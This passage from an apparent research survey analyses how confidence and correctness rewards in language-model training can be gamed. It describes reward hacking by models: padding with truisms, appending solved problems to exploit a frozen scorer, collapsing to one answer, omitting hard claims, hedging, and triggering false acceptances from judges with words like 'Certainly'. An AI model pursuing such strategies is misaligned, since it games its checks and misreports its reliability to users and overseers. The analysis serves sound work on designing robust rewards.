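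The two groups disagree about self-certainty in longer runs. Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 problems and report that accuracy stayed near its peak for two epochs. But in their results, most of the learning seems to have happened early: the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500 after ten steps, and 79.2% and 61.2% in the final evaluation. With reference answers, the scores kept climbing over the same period.

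### Repetition, padding and a single answer for everything

Token rewards encourage a model to manipulate the length and content of its text. Zhao and colleagues tried several in place of self-certainty, including one for low entropy. Repetitive text has low entropy because it is easy to predict. Qwen2.5-1.5B already tended to repeat itself, and after training with the entropy reward it produced the same character regardless of the prompt.

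Rewarding the total log-probability of a response favours short responses, because each added token can only lower the total. A hundred tokens at 90% probability each score −10.5, while twenty score −2.1. Trained on this reward, Qwen2.5-3B rapidly shortened its responses and became less accurate. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding with predictable tokens. Adding a hundred tokens at 99.9% to the hundred-token response improves its average from −0.105 to −0.053. Trained on the average, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer responses until training became unstable.

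Self-certainty held up better, but a model can exploit it too. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model computed the scores. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Length jumped and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. Even with a changing scorer, the first attempt to train a 7-billion-parameter model failed because the model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. Training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem fixed it.

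Majority voting scores only the final answer, so padding doesn't raise the reward. Its characteristic failure is that the model learns to give the same answer whatever the problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 samples. With two of their three training sets, peak accuracy on unseen competition problems was about double the starting level and roughly matched that from training on reference answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of what reference answers achieved, then collapsed. The reward shot up at the same moment because the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

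If training only locked in the most common answer to each question, accuracy would settle near the level of a majority vote. But giving the same answer to every question also earns the full reward, and this may be easier for a network to learn than solving hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw only the milder failure, locking in an answer to each question, when they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Nearly every problem ended up with a single answer, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems the votes quickly become unanimous and training stops, whereas a large set keeps supplying new disagreements to remove.

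Collapse is common in longer runs. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on several models, and all but one failed under prolonged training. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is specialised in mathematics. It remained stable on mathematics with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. A specialised model's most common answer is probably right more often, which would make it easier to reach agreement by solving the problems.

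### Whether disagreement still reveals errors

A graded test will show a fall in accuracy, but checking whether disagreement still helps a user find the remaining errors requires comparing agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong answers after training.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that semantic entropy fell steadily during EMPO training as accuracy rose, and they treat this strong negative correlation as support for their reward. But a trend over training doesn't show that low entropy identifies the questions the trained model answers correctly. In the 100-question example, entropy falls to zero while accuracy rises by eight points, and the AUROC of entropy for spotting a wrong majority answer drops from 1 to 0.5. The same caution applies to Prabhudesai and colleagues' curves, which show confidence and accuracy rising together.

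Zhao and colleagues made a more useful comparison by measuring self-certainty separately for right and wrong responses on MATH-500. The model trained with Intuitor was more certain overall than one trained on correctness, and its self-certainty better distinguished right responses from wrong ones. So a confidence reward doesn't necessarily destroy the signal it is based on, at least in a short run that avoids collapse. But self-certainty is an average over every token of one response, so we can't tell from this result whether repeated samples would still disagree when the model is wrong.

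The variation in correctness within each group of samples also shrank about as much with Intuitor as with a correctness reward. This measure can't show whether errors became more consistent either, because a group of wrong answers has zero variation in correctness whether the answers are identical or different.

The AIME experiment by Shafayat and colleagues is the clearest case of semantic entropy losing its signal. The model gave only one answer to nearly every problem, which puts semantic entropy close to zero for right and wrong answers alike. They judged this by reading the outputs and did not compute an AUROC. Some of the signal can also be lost without an agreement reward, as happened when Yu and colleagues trained Llama on correctness alone.

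Reduced variety also affects users who draw many samples hoping one is right. EMPO raised the chance of at least one right answer among 16 or 32 samples, but with tens or hundreds of samples the original model often caught up and sometimes did better. Training with reference answers had the same effect, so it is not specific to agreement rewards.

### Repairs

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used reference answers only for these, to monitor accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping at the peak on the held-back problems kept performance close to its best elsewhere. Early stopping doesn't undo errors that the samples already agree on.

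They also tried freezing the votes by having the original model answer each problem many times and using its majority answers as labels throughout training. This prevented the collapse and performed about as well as live voting. Freezing had the opposite effect with self-certainty, where the model learned to exploit the frozen scorer. This is probably because a frozen vote fixes one answer per problem, and the model can earn the reward only by giving that answer, whereas a frozen scorer rates any text the model writes, so the model can search for text that scores well.

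Training on easier problems also helps. Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three epochs and performed comparably to training on all of DAPO with reference answers. Selecting problems by the size of the majority also worked, and it requires no reference answers. Larger majorities are more often right, but this filter also keeps problems that the model consistently gets wrong.

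EMPO's own filter skips questions with very high semantic entropy, which suggests that the model is guessing, and those with very low entropy, which leave little to gain. The 6–4 split would probably pass the filter, and the wrong answer would become more common until entropy fell below the lower limit. If that limit were 0.4, training on the question would stop at nine wrong answers out of ten. A little disagreement would remain, unless training on other questions removed it.

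*Co-rewarding* uses rephrased questions. It typically did better than majority voting, whether majority voting used the original questions, the rephrased ones or both, so the extra data alone don't explain the improvement. Rephrasing should help with errors that depend on a question's wording, but less with a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded.

A novelty bonus can also preserve variety, depending on its form. Suppose each sample earns its answer's share s plus a bonus for rarity, c(1 − s), where c sets the bonus's size. The total is c + (1 − c)s. If c is below 1, GRPO's rescaling cancels the bonus. If c is above 1, the advantages reverse, and training favours rare answers whether they are right or wrong. A bonus for unusual reasoning avoids this problem and could preserve several approaches while the final answers converge, though it still can't identify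 which answer is right.

Reference answers can correct errors that a reward for agreement reinforces. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty for one epoch and then on correctness for another. The model scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two epochs on correctness alone, though a difference of 14 problems in single runs could be chance. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards throughout training did no better than correctness alone. Training on self-certainty first suits the strengths of each signal, but training on correctness has to begin before all the samples agree. A correctness reward reverses the push towards the wrong answer while four of the ten sotorasib samples are still right. Once all ten are wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce because they all earn zero.

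## Hedging and vagueness in longer answers

When a model is asked for the racing engineer Rory Byrne's birth year, it chooses only an answer and a confidence level. Writing a paragraph about Byrne also requires it to choose which claims to make, how precise to make them and how to word its uncertainty. These choices can raise its reward without making it better at judging its own reliability.

### What a model gains by choosing its claims

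Suppose a paragraph contains five claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the model marks each one 60%. The average Brier loss is 0.24. If the model adds five truisms at 100% confidence, such as "Formula One cars have wheels", the average falls to 0.12, though the reader learns nothing more. Vaguer claims can also lower the loss. A model with a 60% chance of naming the right birth year might have a 90% chance of naming the right decade.

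The table gives the expected reward for these choices under four ways of scoring the claims, always with honest confidences.

| Reward | Five precise claims | Five truisms added | Five vaguer claims instead | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the average Brier loss | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.09 | undefined |
| Minus the total Brier loss | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Total of correctness minus Brier loss | 1.80 | 6.80 | 4.05 | 0 |
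| Total of correctness minus 0.6 per claim | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |

Averaging the Brier loss over the claims in an answer rewards padding with truisms. Summing the losses removes the benefit of truisms, but the model then scores best by writing nothing. Adding a reward for each correct claim gives the model a reason to write, but every claim then raises the expected score, so longer answers are favoured. Subtracting 0.6 per claim means that claims with less than a 60% chance of being correct no longer raise the expected score, but truisms still do.

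The vaguer claims score higher than the precise ones in every row. Some rewards don't encourage the model to get short answers wrong on purpose, because the expected reward never falls as the chance of being right rises. In a paragraph, though, the model can raise that chance by claiming less.

### Padding with truisms and known falsehoods

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of the original model compares each sentence with evidence and rates its accuracy, also from 0 to 10. The reward averages a log score over the sentences and adds a small bonus for accuracy.

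Averaging encourages truisms, and because the bonus for accuracy is small, the reward can also favor deliberate falsehoods. In the published reward function, a fully accurate sentence marked 10 scores about 33.1 points, and a completely false one marked 0 scores 31.6. A sentence equally likely to be fully accurate or completely false averages only 27.7 when marked 5. Writing a known falsehood and marking it 0 therefore scores higher than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least about a 95% chance of being right.

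The trained models don't seem to have learned this strategy. GRPO changed the average length of Llama's responses from 134 words to 131 and their accuracy from 0.72 to 0.73. The variety of the text hardly changed. Many truisms would have raised accuracy and many falsehoods would have lowered it, so the model probably added few of either, unless their effects cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these measurements that no reward hacking occurred, but none of them measures how specific the sentences are.

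The second test is a better safeguard because the model only adds confidences to text that the original model wrote. It can't improve its score by choosing easier claims, so the gains come from better confidence ratings. On descriptions of people, places and other topics that users had asked chatbots about, the calibration error was 0.025 after GRPO, compared with 0.152 for a model trained only by imitation. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.51. On biographies, which neither model had trained on, the calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.258.

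Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried adding up rewards instead. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, breaks its response into separate claims and gives each one a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, each claim earns

z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε

where ε is a cost per claim, set to 0.6 in their main experiments. The constant 1 makes no difference for a single answer, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. But a response with more claims collects it more often, and it outweighs the cost. At ε = 0.6, a claim that the model knows to be false earns 0.4 if the model marks it 0%, and a truism earns 1.4. An honestly marked claim always increases the total. The model had already trained on staying relevant to the question and making checkable claims, which should limit this kind of padding.

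Liu and Wang observed overconfidence. About 95% of the stated confidences exceeded 0.9, although only 82–84% of the claims were right. One reason they give is that high confidence became an easy default as training made more claims right. The other is that GRPO compares whole responses, whose rewards differ mostly because they make different claims. The reward sizes support the second explanation, since one extra truism adds 1.4, while correcting an overstated 95% to an honest 60% adds only 0.12.

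They therefore trained confidence on pairs of responses that made the same claims. Another language model had corrected the confidences in one response of each pair to match the results of a fact check. They then trained the model to favour the corrected version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other. Because both responses make the same claims, padding and omission can't affect the comparison.

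On FactBench, a set of requests for factual responses, DPO raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but left ECE at 0.16. Training confidence with a Brier reward and GRPO lowered ECE to 0.136 but left AUROC at 0.602. The corrections may explain why DPO didn't improve calibration. They pushed confidence above 0.8 for supported claims and close to 0 for unsupported ones, based on each claim's grade rather than its chance of being right.

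### Leaving out the hard claims

In the last stage of their method, CURE, Liu and Wang give a right claim a reward of 0.4, a wrong claim −0.6, and an omitted claim 0. They apply this reward only to the words of the claims, not to the confidences. This is the abstention payoff with a threshold of 60%, applied to each claim in a paragraph.

On biographies, the original Llama model got 45.7% of its claims right. At that rate, an average claim loses about 0.14 points, so the model can improve its total score by dropping the claims it is least sure of. After training, 65.9% of the claims were right, compared with 47.1% for L2RF, an earlier method that rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance without using confidence. An accuracy score can't show how much of this gain comes from leaving claims out.

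Measuring omission requires a list of what a response should contain, which FactRBench provides as reference claims. Liu and Wang report that recall on it stayed competitive with the original model's at a penalty of 0.6 but fell at 1.0. With a penalty of 1.0, a right claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a full point, so including any claim that might be wrong lowers the expected reward. They measured recall and accuracy on different prompts, so the recall results don't rule out a loss of coverage in the biographies.

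CURE also lets users remove claims below a confidence threshold after the model has written them. This trades coverage for accuracy too, but users can restore the removed claims by lowering the threshold, which they can't do for claims that training has taught the model to omit.

### Claims too vague to be wrong

Reference claims also discourage vagueness if the grader requires the response to match their details. Another fix is to test the response with a question that the model didn't choose. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph on the same topic. A simulated reader gets the paragraph and the original question, then assigns probabilities to possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the true answer.

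Truisms add nothing to this reward because they don't help the reader answer questions, and vagueness lowers it. Suppose the question asks for Byrne's birth year, and the paragraph says only that he was born in the twentieth century. An ideal reader with no other information would give each year a 1% probability, for a reward of ln 0.01, or −4.61. If the paragraph instead names a year with 60% confidence, the reader can give that year 60% and spread the rest over the other 99. If the model is right 60% of the time, the average reward is −2.51, which is higher than for the vague answer even though the guess is wrong 40% of the time.

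Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B on each topic and had another model summarise them. The summary expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared, much like the agreement labels described earlier. They first trained Llama to write such summaries, then used PPO to improve the reader's log score. On TriviaQA, the forecasts of both simulated and human readers had a much lower ECE than with a model trained only to include the right answer, and accuracy was at least as good. The same was true for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions.

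The training reward depends on only one question per paragraph, so it ignores precision on other points. Band and colleagues tested the models on biographies, a task they had not trained on, and checked every claim separately. Even before PPO, the model trained on summaries was more accurate than the one trained for factuality with reinforcement learning. They attribute this surprising result to its higher proportion of less "precise" claims, which still count as correct.

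In the paper's example about Byrne, the model trained for factuality wrote that he was born in 1949 and joined the Williams team in 1981. The model trained on readers' forecasts gave no dates and wrote that it was certain Byrne had had "a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars", which is hard to prove wrong and tells the reader little.

The vagueness that was already present before PPO more likely came from the summaries, since it can't have come from the reader's log score. Samples that disagree about a birth year can still agree that someone was influential, so a summary of what they have in common will tend to keep the vaguer claim.

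### Hedging everything

As with short answers, a proper scoring rule penalises blanket hedging if the model can distinguish some of its correct claims from its incorrect ones. A reward that penalises confident errors much more than needless doubt encourages such hedging.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a reward of this kind. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from Mistral-7B and had a second copy of the model act as a listener, accepting or rejecting each response according to how confident it sounded. They ranked the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

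- a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that the listener rejects
- a right answer that the listener rejects
- a wrong answer that the listener accepts

DPO then trained the speaker to prefer responses with better outcomes.

Suppose a confident right answer or a hedged wrong answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer earns 0.5, and a confident wrong answer earns 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.6 points if it sounds confident and 0.7 if it hedges. If it can't tell which of its answers are right, hedging on all of them scores higher unless it is right at least two-thirds of the time. But a model can also earn the full point by deliberately giving a wrong answer and sounding unsure, so the ranking has the same flaw as a scoring rule that doesn't reward correctness.

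The results suggest that the model learned to hedge selectively. Five people judged responses to about 80 questions whose answers they didn't know.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Both models gave 37 right answers, so there is no sign of deliberate failure. People rejected only one more right answer, whereas blanket hedging would have made them reject many more. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell by almost half.

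On other tests, however, the model's doubt made it less informative. After training, Mistral declined to answer 25.3% of another set of trivia questions, up from 0.8%, although the training data contained no refusals. Many of these refusals were justified, because the original model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained model declined. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. "I don't know" counts as truthful on this test but generally gets no credit for informativeness. Training on correctness alone raised truthfulness only to 0.39, with informativeness at 0.97.

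### Exploiting the simulated reader

A simulated reader is also a language model, so a speaker can learn to produce text that the reader misinterprets. Band and colleagues used a two-part reader that needs little compute. One part lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. A paragraph that led this reader to give 100% to each of two rival answers would earn the highest possible reward whichever answer was true.

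To prevent this, they subtract λ times the gap between the total probability and 1, with λ above 1. Doubling every probability then raises the log score by 0.69 but adds a penalty of λ. They also use a KL penalty to make it harder for the model to drift into unusual text that only the cheap reader would misinterpret.

Neither measure guarantees that people will read the text the same way, so Band and colleagues tested it on readers not used in the reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers' forecasts closely matched those of a larger language model, perhaps partly because the trained model often states percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Band and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may understand a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" differently.

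The listener in LACIE is easier to exploit. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instructed it to ignore its own knowledge, but it had difficulty doing so, so they removed the answer from each response before showing it. The listener then had to judge the response by its tone and supporting detail. Because the grader checked only the final answer, an invented detail that made a right answer more convincing would improve the outcome. Reward models' tendency to favour confident wording poses a similar risk, though LACIE does penalise confidence in wrong answers.

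After training, the model added more detail to its correct answers. It also became more authoritative and sometimes rude, answering a question about the month of the Pearl Harbor attack with "Duh." The automatic tests used the same listener as training, so the large gains, such as AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral, could partly reflect cues that only this listener responds to. The human test is better evidence that expressing doubt was useful, but it measured only whether people accepted the answers, not whether the added details were true.

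## Grader error and label noise

Most of the rewards described so far depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes. Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR rewards honest confidence holds for any yes-or-no verdict, accurate or not, so it guarantees only that a model does best by stating the probability that the grader will mark its answer correct.

### The best report under an imperfect grader

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. An answer passes if it is right and the grader doesn't reject it, or if it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. If its chance of being right is p, its chance of passing is

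m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is m, the probability that the grader marks the answer correct, rather than p, the probability that the answer is correct. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), a model with a 90% chance of being right should state 73%, and a model that is certain to be wrong should state 10%. The best report is always between 10% and 80%. It is too high when p is below one third and too low when p is above it, so training with this grader makes a fairly accurate model underconfident.

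More training data averages out the randomness of single outcomes, but it doesn't change the gap between m and p.

Grader errors also move the threshold for abstaining. If the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions set the threshold at 75%, the model should answer only when m exceeds 75%, which requires p to exceed 93%. At a threshold of 90%, the model should decline every question, because this grader passes an answer that is certain to be correct only 80% of the time.

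### When errors change the ranking

If the error rates are constant and add up to less than 1, m rises with p. The reports are then wrong but still in the right order, so their true AUROC doesn't change. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true probability as (m − a)/(1 − a − b), which turns 73% back into 90%.

If a grader's error rate depends on the question or the style of the answer, the model can learn to rank its answers incorrectly by confidence. Suppose a mathematics checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 40% of correct algebraic expressions and 5% of correct whole numbers. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 54% confidence in an expression with a 90% chance of being correct, and 66.5% in a whole number with a 70% chance. It therefore learns to state more confidence in the less reliable answer. Correcting this would require knowing the checker's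 error rates for each type of answer.

Grader errors can also change which answer the model gives. Under RLCR's joint reward for correctness and confidence, an answer that the grader accepts with probability m has an expected reward of m² if the model states m as its confidence. Suppose the grader normally accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (b = 0.3). An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right then has a 52% chance of being accepted and an expected reward of 0.27. If the model can also write a false answer in a style that the grader accepts 60% of the time, that answer has an expected reward of 0.36, so the model does best by giving it and stating 60% confidence.

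A correctness reward alone would favour the same false answer. The confidence term makes this worse for a reader, because the model now also attaches a fairly high probability to an answer it could identify as false. This couldn't happen with constant error rates, since the grader would accept such an answer only 10% of the time.

### How often real graders err

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that rarely accepts wrong answers but rejects many right ones. The table combines three measurements from their review with the best reports the formula gives, assuming constant error rates.

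| Grader | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | Best report, p = 90% | Best report, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 81% | 0% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 79% | 34% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 55% | 2% |

Training with the rule-based checker or with the judge would teach the model to state almost the same confidence in a reliable answer. The results differ greatly for an answer that is almost certainly wrong, where training with the judge would teach the model to state 34% confidence.

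Rule-based checkers are less accurate outside mathematics. In one comparison, they recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Their accuracy also depends on their settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form. One checker also accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was at least 10,000.

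Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were actually right. This is the share of rejected answers that are right, which can differ widely from b, the share of right answers that the grader rejects. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the grader has a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the grader rejects only 20% of right answers, but two-thirds of the answers it rejects are right.

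Model judges make errors that a model in training could learn to trigger. Some accept a response containing only a colon. Single symbols and generic openings, such as a promise to reason step by step, raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Error rates can also depend on problem difficulty. A judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training confidence with such a judge would make it much too low on hard problems that the model had solved.

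Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers in their mathematics experiment, because a program can check these almost perfectly and checker errors can make training unstable. They also dropped problems that a Llama model solved more than 70% of the time, and ended up with 15,000 of Big-Math's more than 250,000 problems. Using only numerical answers makes the experiment a cleaner test of the reward, but it doesn't show how RLCR behaves on answers that are harder to check, such as algebraic expressions.

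### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Most experiments on grader errors have trained models for accuracy without asking for confidence, and this training tolerates a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

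The formula explains the tolerance. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes a. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − a − b but keeps its sign, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

Grader noise can distort stated confidence even when it leaves the ranking of answers intact, because the best confidence to state depends on the size of m, the probability that the grader marks an answer correct. If the rewards are reversed on 40% of questions and the model can't tell which, its best report for an answer with probability p of being correct is 0.4 + 0.2p. Even a model that is always right should then state 60%, and one that is always wrong should state 40%. A grader that is good enough to train accuracy can therefore be far too noisy to train confidence.

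Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grader errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question or the response. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. A program can check this task perfectly, so they could insert errors into the grader and still track the true accuracy. They didn't train the models' stated confidence.

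Random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected right answers containing a common formatting symbol also mostly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the symbol. False acceptances did more damage. A grader that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost every response earned the full reward and true accuracy stopped improving.

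In two other runs, the grader accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", the model began writing code followed by an arbitrary number instead of real output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. The outcome depended on how much reward the trigger word brought and how often the model already produced it, so the error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly.

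These results suggest that if a model also stated its confidence and could avoid the responses that the grader wrongly rejects, b would fall during training and the best report would move closer to p. If it could trigger false acceptances, a would rise towards 1 and the best report would approach 100% for every answer. In the "python" run, a model that learned this would be almost certain of answers that were almost always wrong, but it would be perfectly calibrated when measured against the training grader's labels.

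Some systematic errors do harm even though the model can't seek them out. When researchers replaced reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Such errors are especially harmful with a confidence reward, because they reward the model for being confident in its most common mistakes.

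### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, training can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do this and tested them on accuracy. The backward correction replaces the grader's verdict, 1 or 0, with

(verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right answer passes 80% of the time and a wrong answer 10%, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, the same as under a perfect grader. The individual rewards vary more than a perfect grader's, and the variability grows as a + b approaches 1.

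The forward correction needs only b. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by b and the update for a rejected response by b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The multipliers average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. Both corrections must be applied after GRPO standardises the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo any correction made earlier.

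To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small judge model and counted how many it accepted. Averaged over six mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 41.1% accuracy with the rule-based checker alone and 43.1% with the forward correction. The other three models gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Letting the small judge overturn rejections lowered accuracy for three of the four models, and using a model judge as the only grader was worse than using the checker for all four.

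They also tested errors that depended on the format of the response. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The model reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one, even though both assume constant error rates. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on references drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates, and that nobody had tested either correction against false acceptances that the model can trigger.

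In principle, the backward correction should also work for stated confidence. RLCR's reward is 2cq − q², where q is the confidence and c is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if not. Replacing c with the corrected verdict gives 2pq − q² on average, so p is again the best report. The same reward is usually written as c − (q − c)², but putting corrected verdicts into that version would square them. In the running example, an honest attempt with less than about a 14% chance of being right would then earn less than certain failure. Cai and colleagues trained only for accuracy, so their experiments don't show how well a corrected confidence reward would work in practice.

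### Correcting the calibration error

Grader errors distort measured calibration in the same way. Suppose a model states 90% and is right 90% of the time. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the grader marks only 73% of its answers right, so the model appears overconfident by 17 points. An equally accurate model that had learned to state 73% would appear perfectly calibrated, although it would be underconfident by 17 points.

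Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the expected calibration error for label noise. In each confidence bin, they take the share of answers marked right, subtract a, divide by 1 − a − b, and compare the result with the average confidence. In the example, this correction turns 73% back into 90%, and the honest model's error falls to zero. They developed the method for fixed yes-or-no predictors, with medical annotation and crowdsourcing in mind, and did not train a language model.

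They stress that neither more test data nor, in general, a majority vote removes the bias. If three graders err independently, each with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, their majority vote still has a = 0.03 and b = 0.10. An answer with a 90% chance of being right would then pass 81% of the time, which is better than the 73% with one grader but still too low.

One can estimate the graders' error rates without knowing any true answers. Two graders mark the same answers, which are split into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group. For each group, one counts how often each grader marks an answer right and how often both do. These six numbers determine the four error rates and the share of right answers in each group, if the groups differ in that share and the graders do better than chance. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a different method for image-style classifiers.

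One method adds a network layer that estimates the pattern of label errors during training, then uses that estimate to calibrate the network on a validation set with noisy labels.

Hanada and Futami's method relies on two assumptions that model judges may violate. The first is that a grader's errors don't depend on the stated confidence, either among right answers or among wrong ones. A judge that prefers confident wording breaks this assumption. The second is that graders err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

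### Underconfidence from noisy labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect a model's confidence. Their model, Laya, takes a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a request, and assigns a probability to each option. It doesn't write text, and its training is supervised, so the study doesn't test stated confidence or reinforcement learning. Khan and Misri replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and kept the test labels unchanged.

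| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 |
| 20%, commonly confused options | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 |

With random errors, confidence fell much faster than accuracy, as the formula predicts. If the model's confidence matched how often its answers agreed with the corrupted labels, the differences in the three random rows would be about −8, −15 and −27 points. The measured values are three or four points higher, perhaps because the model was already overconfident. Khan and Misri also adjusted the final probabilities on a sample with the same share of wrong labels, so the results don't separate the effect of training from that of the adjustment. They ran each noisy setting only once.

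The last row shows why systematic errors are worse. Each wrong label in that row was the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. Accuracy was four points lower than with 20% random errors, but average confidence was almost the same. ECE alone doesn't show all of these changes. It was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% random errors, even though the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

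### Checking with a second grader

Testing a model with the same grader used to train it can't reveal these problems. Suppose a model states 73% confidence on 1,000 answers and the grader accepts 730 of them, but a human check finds that 900 are right. On another 1,000 answers, the model states 60% and the grader accepts 600, but all 600 are false and written in a style the grader tends to accept. The model appears perfectly calibrated in both cases when scored with the training grader.

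RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA has this limitation, because Damani and colleagues graded both the training and the test answers by exact match. On the unfamiliar datasets, they used a Llama-3.1-8B judge or a mathematics checker, and the average ECE was 0.21. Both the grader and the subject matter changed, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from the grader.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only 14 of the 61 that used automated graders compared them with human judgements. To see how much this matters, they had people grade four small models' answers to 300 questions, then ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC under human and automated grading. None of the measures was trained for the experiment.

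Poor graders did the most harm to the best measures. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence ranked first of seven measures under human grading, but its average rank under the poor graders was 4.4. Exact match was among the poor graders in this setting, while the Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini judges were among the good ones.

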